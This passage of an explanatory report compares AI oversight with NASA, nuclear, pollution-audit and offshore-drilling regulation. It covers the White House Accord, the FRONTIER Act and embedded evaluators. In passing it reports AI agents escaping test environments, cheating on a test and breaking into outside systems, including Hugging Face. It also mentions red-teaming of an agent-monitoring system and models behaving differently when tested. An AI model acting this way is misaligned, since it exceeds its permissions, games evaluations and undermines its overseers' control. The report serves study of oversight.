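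NASA's booster managers objected, and one of them, Lawrence Mulloy, asked whether Thiokol wanted to wait until April. Thiokol's staff then left the call to confer. The engineers Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson again argued against launching, but a senior manager told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers agreed to the launch without asking the engineers to vote. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off.

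Thiokol's managers, but not its engineers, had the power to delay the launch, since a NASA manager on the call had said he would not launch against the contractor's advice. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry for which Feynman wrote his appendix, found that the senior NASA officials who approved the launch never heard about the argument. Nobody had invited a safety officer to the call. At the Marshall centre, which oversaw the boosters, safety staff worked under the managers whose work they were supposed to check. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, told the commission that he had opposed the launch. Thiokol removed him from his post, then restored him after members of Congress protested.

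Better analysis might have helped the engineers. Those on the call looked at temperature only among flights with damaged seals, which hid most of its effect. All four of the coldest launches had damaged seals, compared with three of about twenty warmer ones.

### How deviations came to seem normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how NASA came to tolerate the seal erosion that Feynman criticised. Hot gas first eroded a seal on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. The engineers investigated, concluded that the seal had enough margin to work anyway, and recommended flying again. When worse damage appeared on later flights, the engineers and managers compared it with the damage they had already accepted rather than with the original design. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance.

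Vaughan found that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, and that Thiokol's engineers had themselves approved the earlier flights. On the night of the call, the engineers were asking to reverse a judgement they had made many times. NASA customarily demanded quantitative evidence for such a change, and they had little. Vaughan's account explains why managers and engineers accepted damage to the seals for years, but it is less able to explain why managers overruled the people who knew the seals best in the last half hour.

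Protecting objectors would have done little during those earlier years, because the people closest to the seals saw nothing they thought worth protesting. A reviewer from outside the group who compared each flight with the original requirement might have noticed that standards were slipping. An AI developer's standards could slip in the same way if it relaxed a capability threshold whenever a model came close to it and no harm followed.

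### Columbia and the call for an independent technical authority

After Challenger, NASA set up a safety office at its headquarters whose head reported directly to the agency's chief. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The design requirements did not allow foam to strike the shuttle, but it had done so on many flights, and managers had come to treat the damage as routine repair work. Engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven people on board.

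The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, found that managers had reversed the burden of proof. Engineers had to show that the shuttle was unsafe, which they could not do without pictures of the possible damage. Safety staff attended the meetings but challenged little. They depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding, and the programme's managers could waive technical requirements while also being responsible for cost and schedule.

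The board called for an independent technical authority that would own the technical requirements and have the sole power to waive them. It would decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Under this arrangement, a manager would have needed the authority's permission to keep flying despite the loss of foam.

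Both inquiries worked backwards from a disaster, so they show little about how often overruled engineers were wrong. If any worried engineer could have grounded a shuttle, NASA might rarely have flown. The reform after Challenger is still informative, because it gave the safety office a better reporting line but left control of money and waivers largely with the programme, and within two decades managers were again accepting a known defect.

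### The White House Accord

Six AI companies have now promised to set up internal oversight of their own. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers:

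1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
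4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The first layer resembles the first of the three lines, but the second is harder to match to a line. The checking team is supposed to find problems and see that they get fixed. If it takes charge of the repairs, it may end up judging its own work, which is why the three lines model keeps internal audit separate from management. The Accord does not specify who the team's head should report to, who should fund the team, or whether the team can delay a release.

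On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have its independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditor may therefore start work a month before it has minimum standards to test against.

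### The case for self-policing and its critics

Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The best argument for self-policing is that the companies know their models better than any official does. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* adds that a government rule prescribing each safeguard could soon be obsolete, while a duty to have controls and test them might last longer. Self-policing can also start quickly, with the first deadlines falling about three months after the signing. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that internal checks can catch a faulty process before it harms anybody, and that letting companies choose their auditors avoids the usual problems of government licensing.

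Companies also have some reason to keep their word. In WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, points out that companies need a sceptical public to trust their products. Many of the companies' staff, who see models before outsiders do, also worry about the risks. In late September, OpenAI announced that it would not release its model GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*.

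But the same companies' controls had recently failed. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. According to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems, and some of the affected organisations never noticed. An internal team might have caught these failures sooner, but the Accord does not penalise a company for setting up a weak one.

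In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the US committee that reviews foreign investments criticised the Accord's wording. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. The former official argued that a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody can show that a company has broken such a promise. This criticism is slightly too strong, since the Accord also states that the companies "are committed to doing this", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The former official also objected that the Accord leaves commercial incentives unchanged, which does not depend on the wording.

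The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could act against a company that breaks a public promise. The Cato Institute and WBOI's interview with Mehta both identify this as the likely means of enforcement. It would probably work better for specific promises than for vague ones. Investigators can establish whether a company hired an auditor by 31 December, but they would find it much harder to prove that its controls were not "robust", a term the Accord leaves undefined. The commission could not act on this basis against a new company that never signed the Accord.

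The companies also do not have to publish what their auditors find. The National Law Review warns that the public may have to take a company's word that its model passed. A confidential report can still help directors, and auditors may speak more frankly in private. But if the directors ignore the report, outsiders may not find out until something goes wrong. The Accord does not specify what the committee must do about a serious warning, and it does not delay a release while the committee decides.

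### How OpenAI and Anthropic arrange oversight

At OpenAI, a board committee can stop a release. Fortune (2024) reported that when the company reorganised its Safety and Security Committee in September 2024, Altman left and the committee, which could previously only make recommendations, gained the authority to delay launches. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the business. The Foundation describes the committee's remit as safety and security across all of OpenAI. Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. Paul Christiano, a newer member, comes from the US government's centre for AI standards and attends the business's board as a non-voting observer.

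Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had used its power to delay model releases, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). The group, which is critical of OpenAI's restructuring, calls this "limited evidence" that the nonprofit is trying to do its job. It also reports that the business must consider only its mission, not profit, when making safety decisions. That puts the committee in a stronger position than the safety staff at NASA before Challenger. But the committee was small, with four members when Fortune (2025) described it, and a part-time chair depends heavily on what the company's staff choose to report.

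Anthropic relies more on a written policy and a separate trust. Early versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of ability. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It is organised around a safety roadmap and periodic risk reports, and it provides for outside review. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi says the policy's most important commitments include points at which senior executives, the board and the trust can veto a large advance in capabilities. But the company can change the policy at any time, so thezvi concludes that it depends on trusting Anthropic.

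The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, which gives it influence that an advisory panel would lack. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the trust regular briefings, the right to request an outside review of a risk report, and the power to approve or reject the reviewer that management proposes.

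## Outside auditors and evaluators

A board that hears about risks only from its own company's staff can ask an outsider to check their claims. The six companies that signed the White House Accord have each promised to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. An audit can establish whether a company followed its own safety policy, whether that policy is good enough, or whether a particular model is safe, and a company can pass on the first question but fail on the other two.

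### Three questions for an auditor

Suppose a developer's policy is to test every new model for help with biological weapons before release. An auditor checks compliance by reading the test records, comparing their dates with the release date and interviewing the people who approved the release. The auditor may never have to run the model. A company with an undemanding policy can pass such an audit easily. Illinois will require such an audit every year from 2028, the first American state to do so, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

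To judge whether the policy is adequate, the auditor has to know why the company believes its tests and safeguards are enough. This requires unredacted risk assessments, results the company chose not to publish, and enough expertise to argue with its researchers. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument about the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development (METR, 2026). For an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR used internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees.

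To judge whether a model is safe, an evaluator needs access to the model and time to experiment with it. A version without safeguards helps show what an attacker could get from the model, and the model's written reasoning may show why it acted as it did. The evaluator also needs to know how the company trained the model and who will be able to use it. For a pilot exercise described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Even full access cannot settle whether a model is safe, because the model may behave differently in tests than in use.

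### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on outside auditors comes from factories in western India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and reports to the plant and to the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Yet a plant could reportedly buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $210 at the time), when a thorough audit cost 20,000 to 40,000 rupees. Some auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

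Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They studied 473 plants, mostly textile plants, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 for a new scheme that ran through 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

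Under the new scheme, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. A central fund paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a thorough audit. Independent technical experts repeated a random fifth of the auditors' visits, typically about six days later. In the second year the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

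False reporting was clearest in the readings for airborne particles. Under the old scheme, 73 percent of auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, meaning between 75 and 100 percent of it. Re-checks at the same group of plants put only 19 percent in that range, and the true readings were generally much higher. Under the new scheme, auditors put 39 percent of readings just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the re-checks. The reform therefore cut the excess by about half, from 54 percentage points to 25. Reports also became more accurate for the other pollutants.

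About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollutant concentrations were about 0.2 standard deviations lower on average at plants in the new scheme. The researchers also had government inspectors visit some plants about four times a year instead of twice. The inspectors cited those plants for more violations, but the plants' pollution did not fall measurably. The researchers think this is because several steps still separated an inspection from a penalty.

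The experiment is strong evidence that an auditor's report depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. It also shows that qualifications and rotation may not be enough to keep auditors honest. Because the researchers changed assignment, payment and re-checking together, they could not tell which mattered most.

The lesson about incentives probably applies to AI auditors too, but the remedy is harder to copy. Two engineers who sample the same chimney a few days apart should get similar numbers, while two competent experts may disagree about whether an AI company's safeguards are adequate. Repeating an AI audit could expose an auditor who skipped the tests, but not one who ran the same flawed tests as everyone else. Gujarat also had more willing auditors than the scheme needed, which made random assignment easy. Many plants there reportedly already owned pollution-control equipment but did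 not run it, whereas an AI developer that gets an honest bad report may not know how to fix the problem.

### Inspection by peers in nuclear power

American nuclear companies also keep plants from choosing their own inspectors, through the jointly funded Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They founded it in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission had blamed the accident on poor training and management as well as equipment, and had urged the industry to set and police higher standards. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO.

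INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff on loan from other plants, who know what good operation looks like and can recognise a shortcut. The team compares the plant with the industry's best practice, not just the legal minimum, and INPO then rates it.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) cannot close a plant, but companies have had strong reasons to listen to it. The political scientist Joseph Rees called the industry's members "hostages of each other" in a 1994 book of that name, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against them all. INPO discusses ratings at a meeting of the companies' chief executives, where a poor rating is embarrassing. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Companies also face a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close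 a plant. In 1987 it shut down Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the plant's owner a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's two top executives soon left.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its plant reports confidential, which encourages staff to be frank but leaves the public unable to judge the inspections. The inspections can also miss serious faults. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO nor the federal inspectors had caught the damage.

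AI companies share some of the nuclear industry's exposure, since a disaster at one company could bring strict rules for all of them. But most nuclear companies of the 1980s sold electricity in separate territories and lost little by showing each other how they ran their plants. AI developers compete for the same customers and have valuable secret methods, so a developer would be reluctant to let a rival's engineers inspect its training runs. A jointly funded body with its own permanent staff would avoid this problem, but it would lack the fresh operating experience that INPO gets from other plants.

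### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (H.R. 9925), would instead have the government license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to assess the largest AI developers. It sorts developers into three tiers, and those in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below. The money thresholds apply to a developer and its affiliates together over the previous three years.

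| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outsider for a yearly compliance audit |
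| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

The yearly audit checks whether a developer followed its own framework. The licensed verifier must judge whether the framework and the company's implementation of it are adequate. They are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large both are.

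This differs from the fixed limits used in nuclear power and aviation, because a useful enough model could justify a large risk. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion of benefits but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a million deaths. If a verifier values each life at $10 million, the expected harm is $10 billion, and the model passes. Few nuclear regulators would accept a risk close to that. The result depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. If the true chance were 1 in 50, the expected harm would be $200 billion and the model would fail. The bill requires officials to write minimum requirements for assessments, which could narrow the range of results, but it does not set a limit on risk.

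A verifier would have access on request to unredacted records, systems and staff. The developer could impose security rules, but only ones narrowly designed to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. If the developer restricted the verifier's work in any important way, the verifier would have to describe the restriction in its report.

The verifier would report at least every six months to the developer and a new Under Secretary of Commerce at the same time, so the developer could not rewrite the findings first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would respond to any recommended fixes, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether that response was adequate. The developer would also publish a redacted version of the report. If the verifier later concluded that new information overturned a favourable finding, it would have to report that within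 seven days.

Under the bill, a verifier that decided a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, so that the Secretary could consider an emergency order. The bill is weaker on less immediate dangers. It would fine a developer up to $1 million a day for denying access or failing to respond to a report, but it sets no penalty for rejecting the recommended fix. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the licensed-verifier model, welcomed the bill but asked for powers to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

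Fathom favours licensing several competing verifiers, arguing that they can improve their methods faster than Congress can rewrite a law. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The verifier would also be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. This immunity would make it easier to find firms willing to do the work, but the threat of losing the licence would then be their main incentive to do it well.

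Catastrophes are too rare to show which verifiers are careless, so this threat would depend on officials checking the verifiers' work. The bill would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, like the re-checks in Gujarat. Unlike the Gujarat scheme, the bill does not require officials to re-check a fixed share of assessments. It also leaves each developer to choose and pay its own verifier.

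Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, would review the market for verifiers every year. It would count the licensed verifiers and assess whether they could meet demand, what kept new ones from entering, and how independent they were of the AI industry.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would expand independent verification, let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, and leave stronger state laws in force. The full text was still not public ten days later (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*), and Obernolte had not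 agreed to the changes by 1 December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The bill has not become law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027.

### Embedded evaluators

An evaluator who visits for a few weeks sees what the company has prepared. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed permanently embedding outside evaluators in each frontier company, with access like an employee's. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both its training process and its finished models. A flaw in training may be easier to find during training than in the finished model.

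Amodei wanted companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities, and saw embedded evaluators as the way to verify any promise to do so. The immediate cause of his plan was an incident in which OpenAI's agents, while trying to cheat on a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei committed Anthropic to the plan without waiting for its rivals, and asked governments to require the same of them. OpenAI has since made a similar commitment, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

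Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, to lead the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company computers, office space and access to internal tools much like that of its own risk teams. Employees may talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment risk. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models as still off limits. The architecture could matter to a safety assessment because a model's design affects how well anyone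 can monitor its reasoning.

METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require it to redact information in narrow, predefined categories, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. This was a real concession, since Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, according to CNA.

Anthropic gives outside evaluators three levels of access, and METR is so far the only one at the highest, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Like METR, evaluators at the middle level can publish without permission, but they get less information. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a company risk report, is at the lowest level and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

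Outsiders with close access have found faults that companies had missed. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehaviour, and had found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March also found new ones.

Amodei and Anthropic both compare embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Those examiners have legal powers, whereas Anthropic's evaluators depend on an agreement that the company is not legally required to keep. Even legal powers did not make the banking system safe, and Citigroup needed a government rescue in 2008 after years of having resident examiners. Evaluators who work alongside the staff they oversee may learn more than visitors would, but they may also come to accept the staff's assumptions.

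### Payment, expertise and competition

The Gujarat results strongly support the objection to having clients pay their auditors. Auditors know that a developer that dislikes their conclusions can hire someone else next year. This problem may be worse in AI because there are few clients, and an auditor with only two could lose half its income if one left. Moving the work inside the company would not help, as Boeing's employees had a similar conflict of interest when they certified aircraft on the regulator's behalf.

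The FRONTIER Act would stop a developer from making a compliance auditor's fee depend on the result, and would bar either from holding a financial interest in the other. Those rules would prevent crude bribery, but the auditor would still want to be hired again. METR avoids this problem by refusing payment for its evaluations, according to METR's *Featured Research*, although companies give it access to models and free use of them. METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments over six months in 2026. But donors may not pay for every audit that a law requires. A levy on developers could fund those audits, with a public body choosing the auditor. This arrangement would keep the part of the Gujarat reform that is easiest to copy.

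Another objection is that hardly anyone is qualified. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and miss whatever they did not reach. Thieves can also get into a company's systems through its auditor. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

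The shortage is less severe for some jobs than for others. Accounting firms could learn to check whether a company followed its written policy, leaving the few specialists in AI risk to judge whether the policy is adequate. The FRONTIER Act would let verifiers subcontract parts of an assessment, and would not require an assessment until a year after officials had licensed a verifier able to take on a client. Training more people will not be enough if they have no agreed standard to apply. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said at a panel that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit measures (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

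A shortage of verifiers could also protect the leading companies from competition. They can afford high fees and may book the best verifiers first, so a newer rival would have to wait. The FRONTIER Act limits this by requiring a licensed verifier only for developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI, for whom the fee would be a small cost. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so a start-up would be exempt for years. Once the system was running, however, a company that grew into the top tier would have 90 days to hire a verifier, and if all of them were busy, it could face fines of up to $1 million a day. Congress might learn of such a shortage from the yearly market review, but the bill does not provide the extension or temporary government assessor that the company would need.

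## Dedicated government agencies

A verifier can report that a company's safeguards are inadequate, but only a public authority can fine the company or keep its product off the market. Governments have given dedicated agencies these powers over nuclear energy, aviation and medicines. Several lawmakers now want an agency for AI too, though some existing public bodies that work on AI can only test and advise.

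### The parts of an agency

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American nuclear plants, has all the usual parts of a regulator, including a mandate, the law that states its purpose and whom it covers. The NRC's mandate is to protect the public from the dangers of civilian nuclear materials. A court can overturn decisions that exceed an agency's mandate, so an agency set up for one hazard cannot simply take on another.

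Legislators rarely know enough to write technical details into a law, so they let an agency make binding rules. An American agency normally publishes a draft, invites anyone to comment, responds to the important comments and issues a final rule. This often takes more than a year.

Licensing requires a company to get approval before it goes ahead, rather than leaving it free to act until somebody stops it. A company that wants to run a nuclear reactor in the United States, for example, must first convince the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the plant will be safe. The NRC then stations inspectors at the plant, and can fine the owner or shut the reactor down if they find serious faults. An owner who disagrees can ask for a hearing and later appeal to a federal court. People who live nearby can also ask for a hearing on a licence if they think the agency is being too lenient.

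The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates, but Congress decides how much it may spend. An agency needs enough money and staff to use its legal powers. If it has too few inspectors, it cannot visit every plant, and a shortage of engineers to review applications delays licensing.

### Three styles of regulation

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes three styles of rule. Suppose a regulator wants to keep thieves from stealing the weights of a frontier model. Technology-based regulation would prescribe a method, such as encrypting the weights and having two employees approve every copy. Performance-based regulation would set a result, such as no thefts, and leave the method to the company. Management-based regulation would require the company to work out how a thief might get in, choose its own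 protections, check that they work and fix those that don't.

Rules that prescribe a method suit an industry in which firms work in similar ways and the technology changes slowly, because one good solution will fit almost everyone for years. Rules that require a result suit a hazard that the regulator can easily measure, such as smoke from a chimney, and they let firms look for the least expensive way to comply. If firms differ widely and the regulator cannot easily measure the result, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for management-based rules, since firms know far more than the regulator about their own risks.

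American meat inspection shows why a regulator might change its approach. For most of the twentieth century, government inspectors checked carcasses by sight and smell, which rarely detects bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry companies to identify the hazards at every stage of processing and the points where they could control them. At each point, the company must set a limit, such as a minimum cooking temperature, monitor compliance, correct any breach and keep records for inspectors. The company doesn't need advance approval for its plan, but officials can penalise it later if the plan is inadequate or if it ships contaminated food.

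Frontier AI fits the same description, because catastrophes are too rare to yield useful statistics and developers change their methods every few months. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warned that a company following a fixed list of safety requirements could spend 95 percent of its compliance effort on the ones that matter little, while the list missed some of the largest risks. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own voluntary policy.

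Giving firms this freedom works only if they have a reason to use it well. Coglianese and Lazer model the decision in two steps. Planning costs the firm C. Carrying out the plan then brings it a net gain of M, which can be negative, and which the firm learns only after it has planned. The regulator sets an expected penalty of P₁ for failing to plan and P₂ for failing to carry out the plan. Writing E(M) for the gain the firm expects beforehand, it will do each step if:

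- Plan: E(M) − C > −P₁
- Carry out the plan: M > −P₂

Suppose an AI developer could spend $2 million to study how thieves might steal its model's weights, and it expects the resulting improvements to be worth $1 million to it. It will skip the study unless the expected penalty for skipping it is more than $1 million. Suppose it does the study and finds that the only good fix would cost it $5 million more than it would gain, but would spare other people $50 million in expected harm. It will install the fix only if the expected penalty for leaving it out is more than $5 million. If officials catch one such failure in ten, the fine would have to be more than $50 million, but the maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

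Penalising developers only for failing to carry out a plan can backfire. A developer that must fix every danger it finds has a reason not to look, or to hide what it finds, so the regulator must also require developers to look for dangers. Massachusetts law, by contrast, requires firms to plan how to reduce their use of toxic chemicals but not to carry out the plan. In one survey, about 80 percent of facilities still reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Many of those projects probably paid for themselves by saving on chemicals, but an AI safeguard that mainly protects people outside the company would not pay for itself.

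Even supporters of management-based rules doubt that these rules are enough on their own. Coglianese and Nash concluded in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that the rules' effects on pollution were unlikely to be large or reliable enough for them to be the main way to protect the environment. An AI regulator could require specific methods where good practice is already clear, as it is for much of computer security, and use management-based rules for dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure.

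### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over the wartime atomic bomb programme. A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies and required the commission both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from it. Electricity companies were wary of the expensive, unproven technology, so the commission offered them research and subsidies. Strict safety rules would have worked against this effort by making reactors harder to sell.

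The conflict became hard to ignore as reactors grew larger. Large reactors depended on an emergency system to flood the core with cooling water if a pipe burst. In tests on a small model in Idaho around 1970, most of the water escaped before it reached the core. The commission issued new rules and said they were adequate, but some of its own experts disagreed at public hearings that began in 1972. A federal court had also ruled in 1971 that the commission was not properly considering the environmental effects of new plants.

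By 1974, both critics and supporters of nuclear power wanted to break up the Atomic Energy Commission. Critics objected to its conflict of interest in both promoting and regulating nuclear power. President Nixon, responding to the oil embargo of 1973, wanted one agency to concentrate on energy research and another to license plants faster. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and gave research, promotion and nuclear weapons to a body that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

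Attitudes changed slowly after the split, partly because the NRC inherited the old commission's regulatory staff. The presidential commission that investigated the 1979 Three Mile Island accident still saw signs of the promotional outlook at the NRC. In 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for inspection by the end of the year, but the agency let the owner wait until February 2002. Workers then found the hole in the reactor lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the owner's financial losses had strongly influenced the decision, but the NRC's chairman disputed this finding.

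### Why Deepwater Horizon ended the Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service, which the Interior Department set up in 1982, leased areas of the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the proceeds, and regulated drilling safety. More leasing and faster drilling increased the proceeds, which came to billions of dollars a year, while safety inspections could only delay them.

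On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, and oil flowed from the well for 87 days. Shortly before the blowout, the crew misread a pressure test that indicated the well was not sealed. The Minerals Management Service, the US agency that regulated offshore drilling, neither required that test nor explained how to do it. It had written most of its rules for shallower water. Since the early 1990s it had considered requiring companies to manage their own safety risks, but it had left this voluntary.

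The national commission that investigated the disaster found that revenue had taken priority over safety, and that the service lacked the money, training and engineering experience to oversee deepwater drilling. The service had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf. Some staff were also too close to the companies. The department's inspector general found that inspectors at a Louisiana office had accepted hunting trips and sports tickets, and that one had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating for a job there.

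By October 2011, the Interior Department had divided the Minerals Management Service's work among separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue. It also made safety management plans compulsory. But the leasing and safety bureaus still answered to the same assistant secretary, and in 2016 the Government Accountability Office reported that the reorganisation had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in oversight.

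### Regulatory capture and the limits of separation

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argues that this is the normal result of regulation, because a rule matters far more to a few firms than to each member of the public. Suppose a rule costs one company $100 million and saves 100 million people $2 each. The public gains twice what the company loses, but the company will hire lawyers and lobbyists to fight the rule, while hardly anyone will write a letter to save $2.

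Capture can happen without bribery, when officials depend on companies for information, hope to work for them one day, or come to see problems as the industry's engineers do. The gifts and job offers at the Minerals Management Service fit the popular idea of capture, but at the Atomic Energy Commission, the law gave officials a stake in the industry's success.

Separating safety regulation from the job of promoting an industry or collecting revenue from it removes the regulator's stake in the industry's growth. The head of a safety agency no longer has to explain a fall in lease revenue or a shortage of new reactors, and another department that wants a rule relaxed has to argue for it from outside the agency. Separation does not give the agency its own source of information or enough inspectors, keep its staff from leaving for better-paid jobs in industry, or protect it from the politicians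 who control its budget and choose its leaders.

Separation can also make a regulator too cautious, because the public will blame a safety agency for an accident but probably not for a useful plant that nobody built. Critics have long accused the NRC of this, and in 2024 Congress told it to update its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. Someone still has to weigh a technology's benefits against its risks. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would license private verifiers, would leave that judgment to the verifiers.

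### Agencies for AI

Existing bodies and proposals differ most in whether they could keep a model off the market.

| Body or proposal | Power over a release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | None | Operating |
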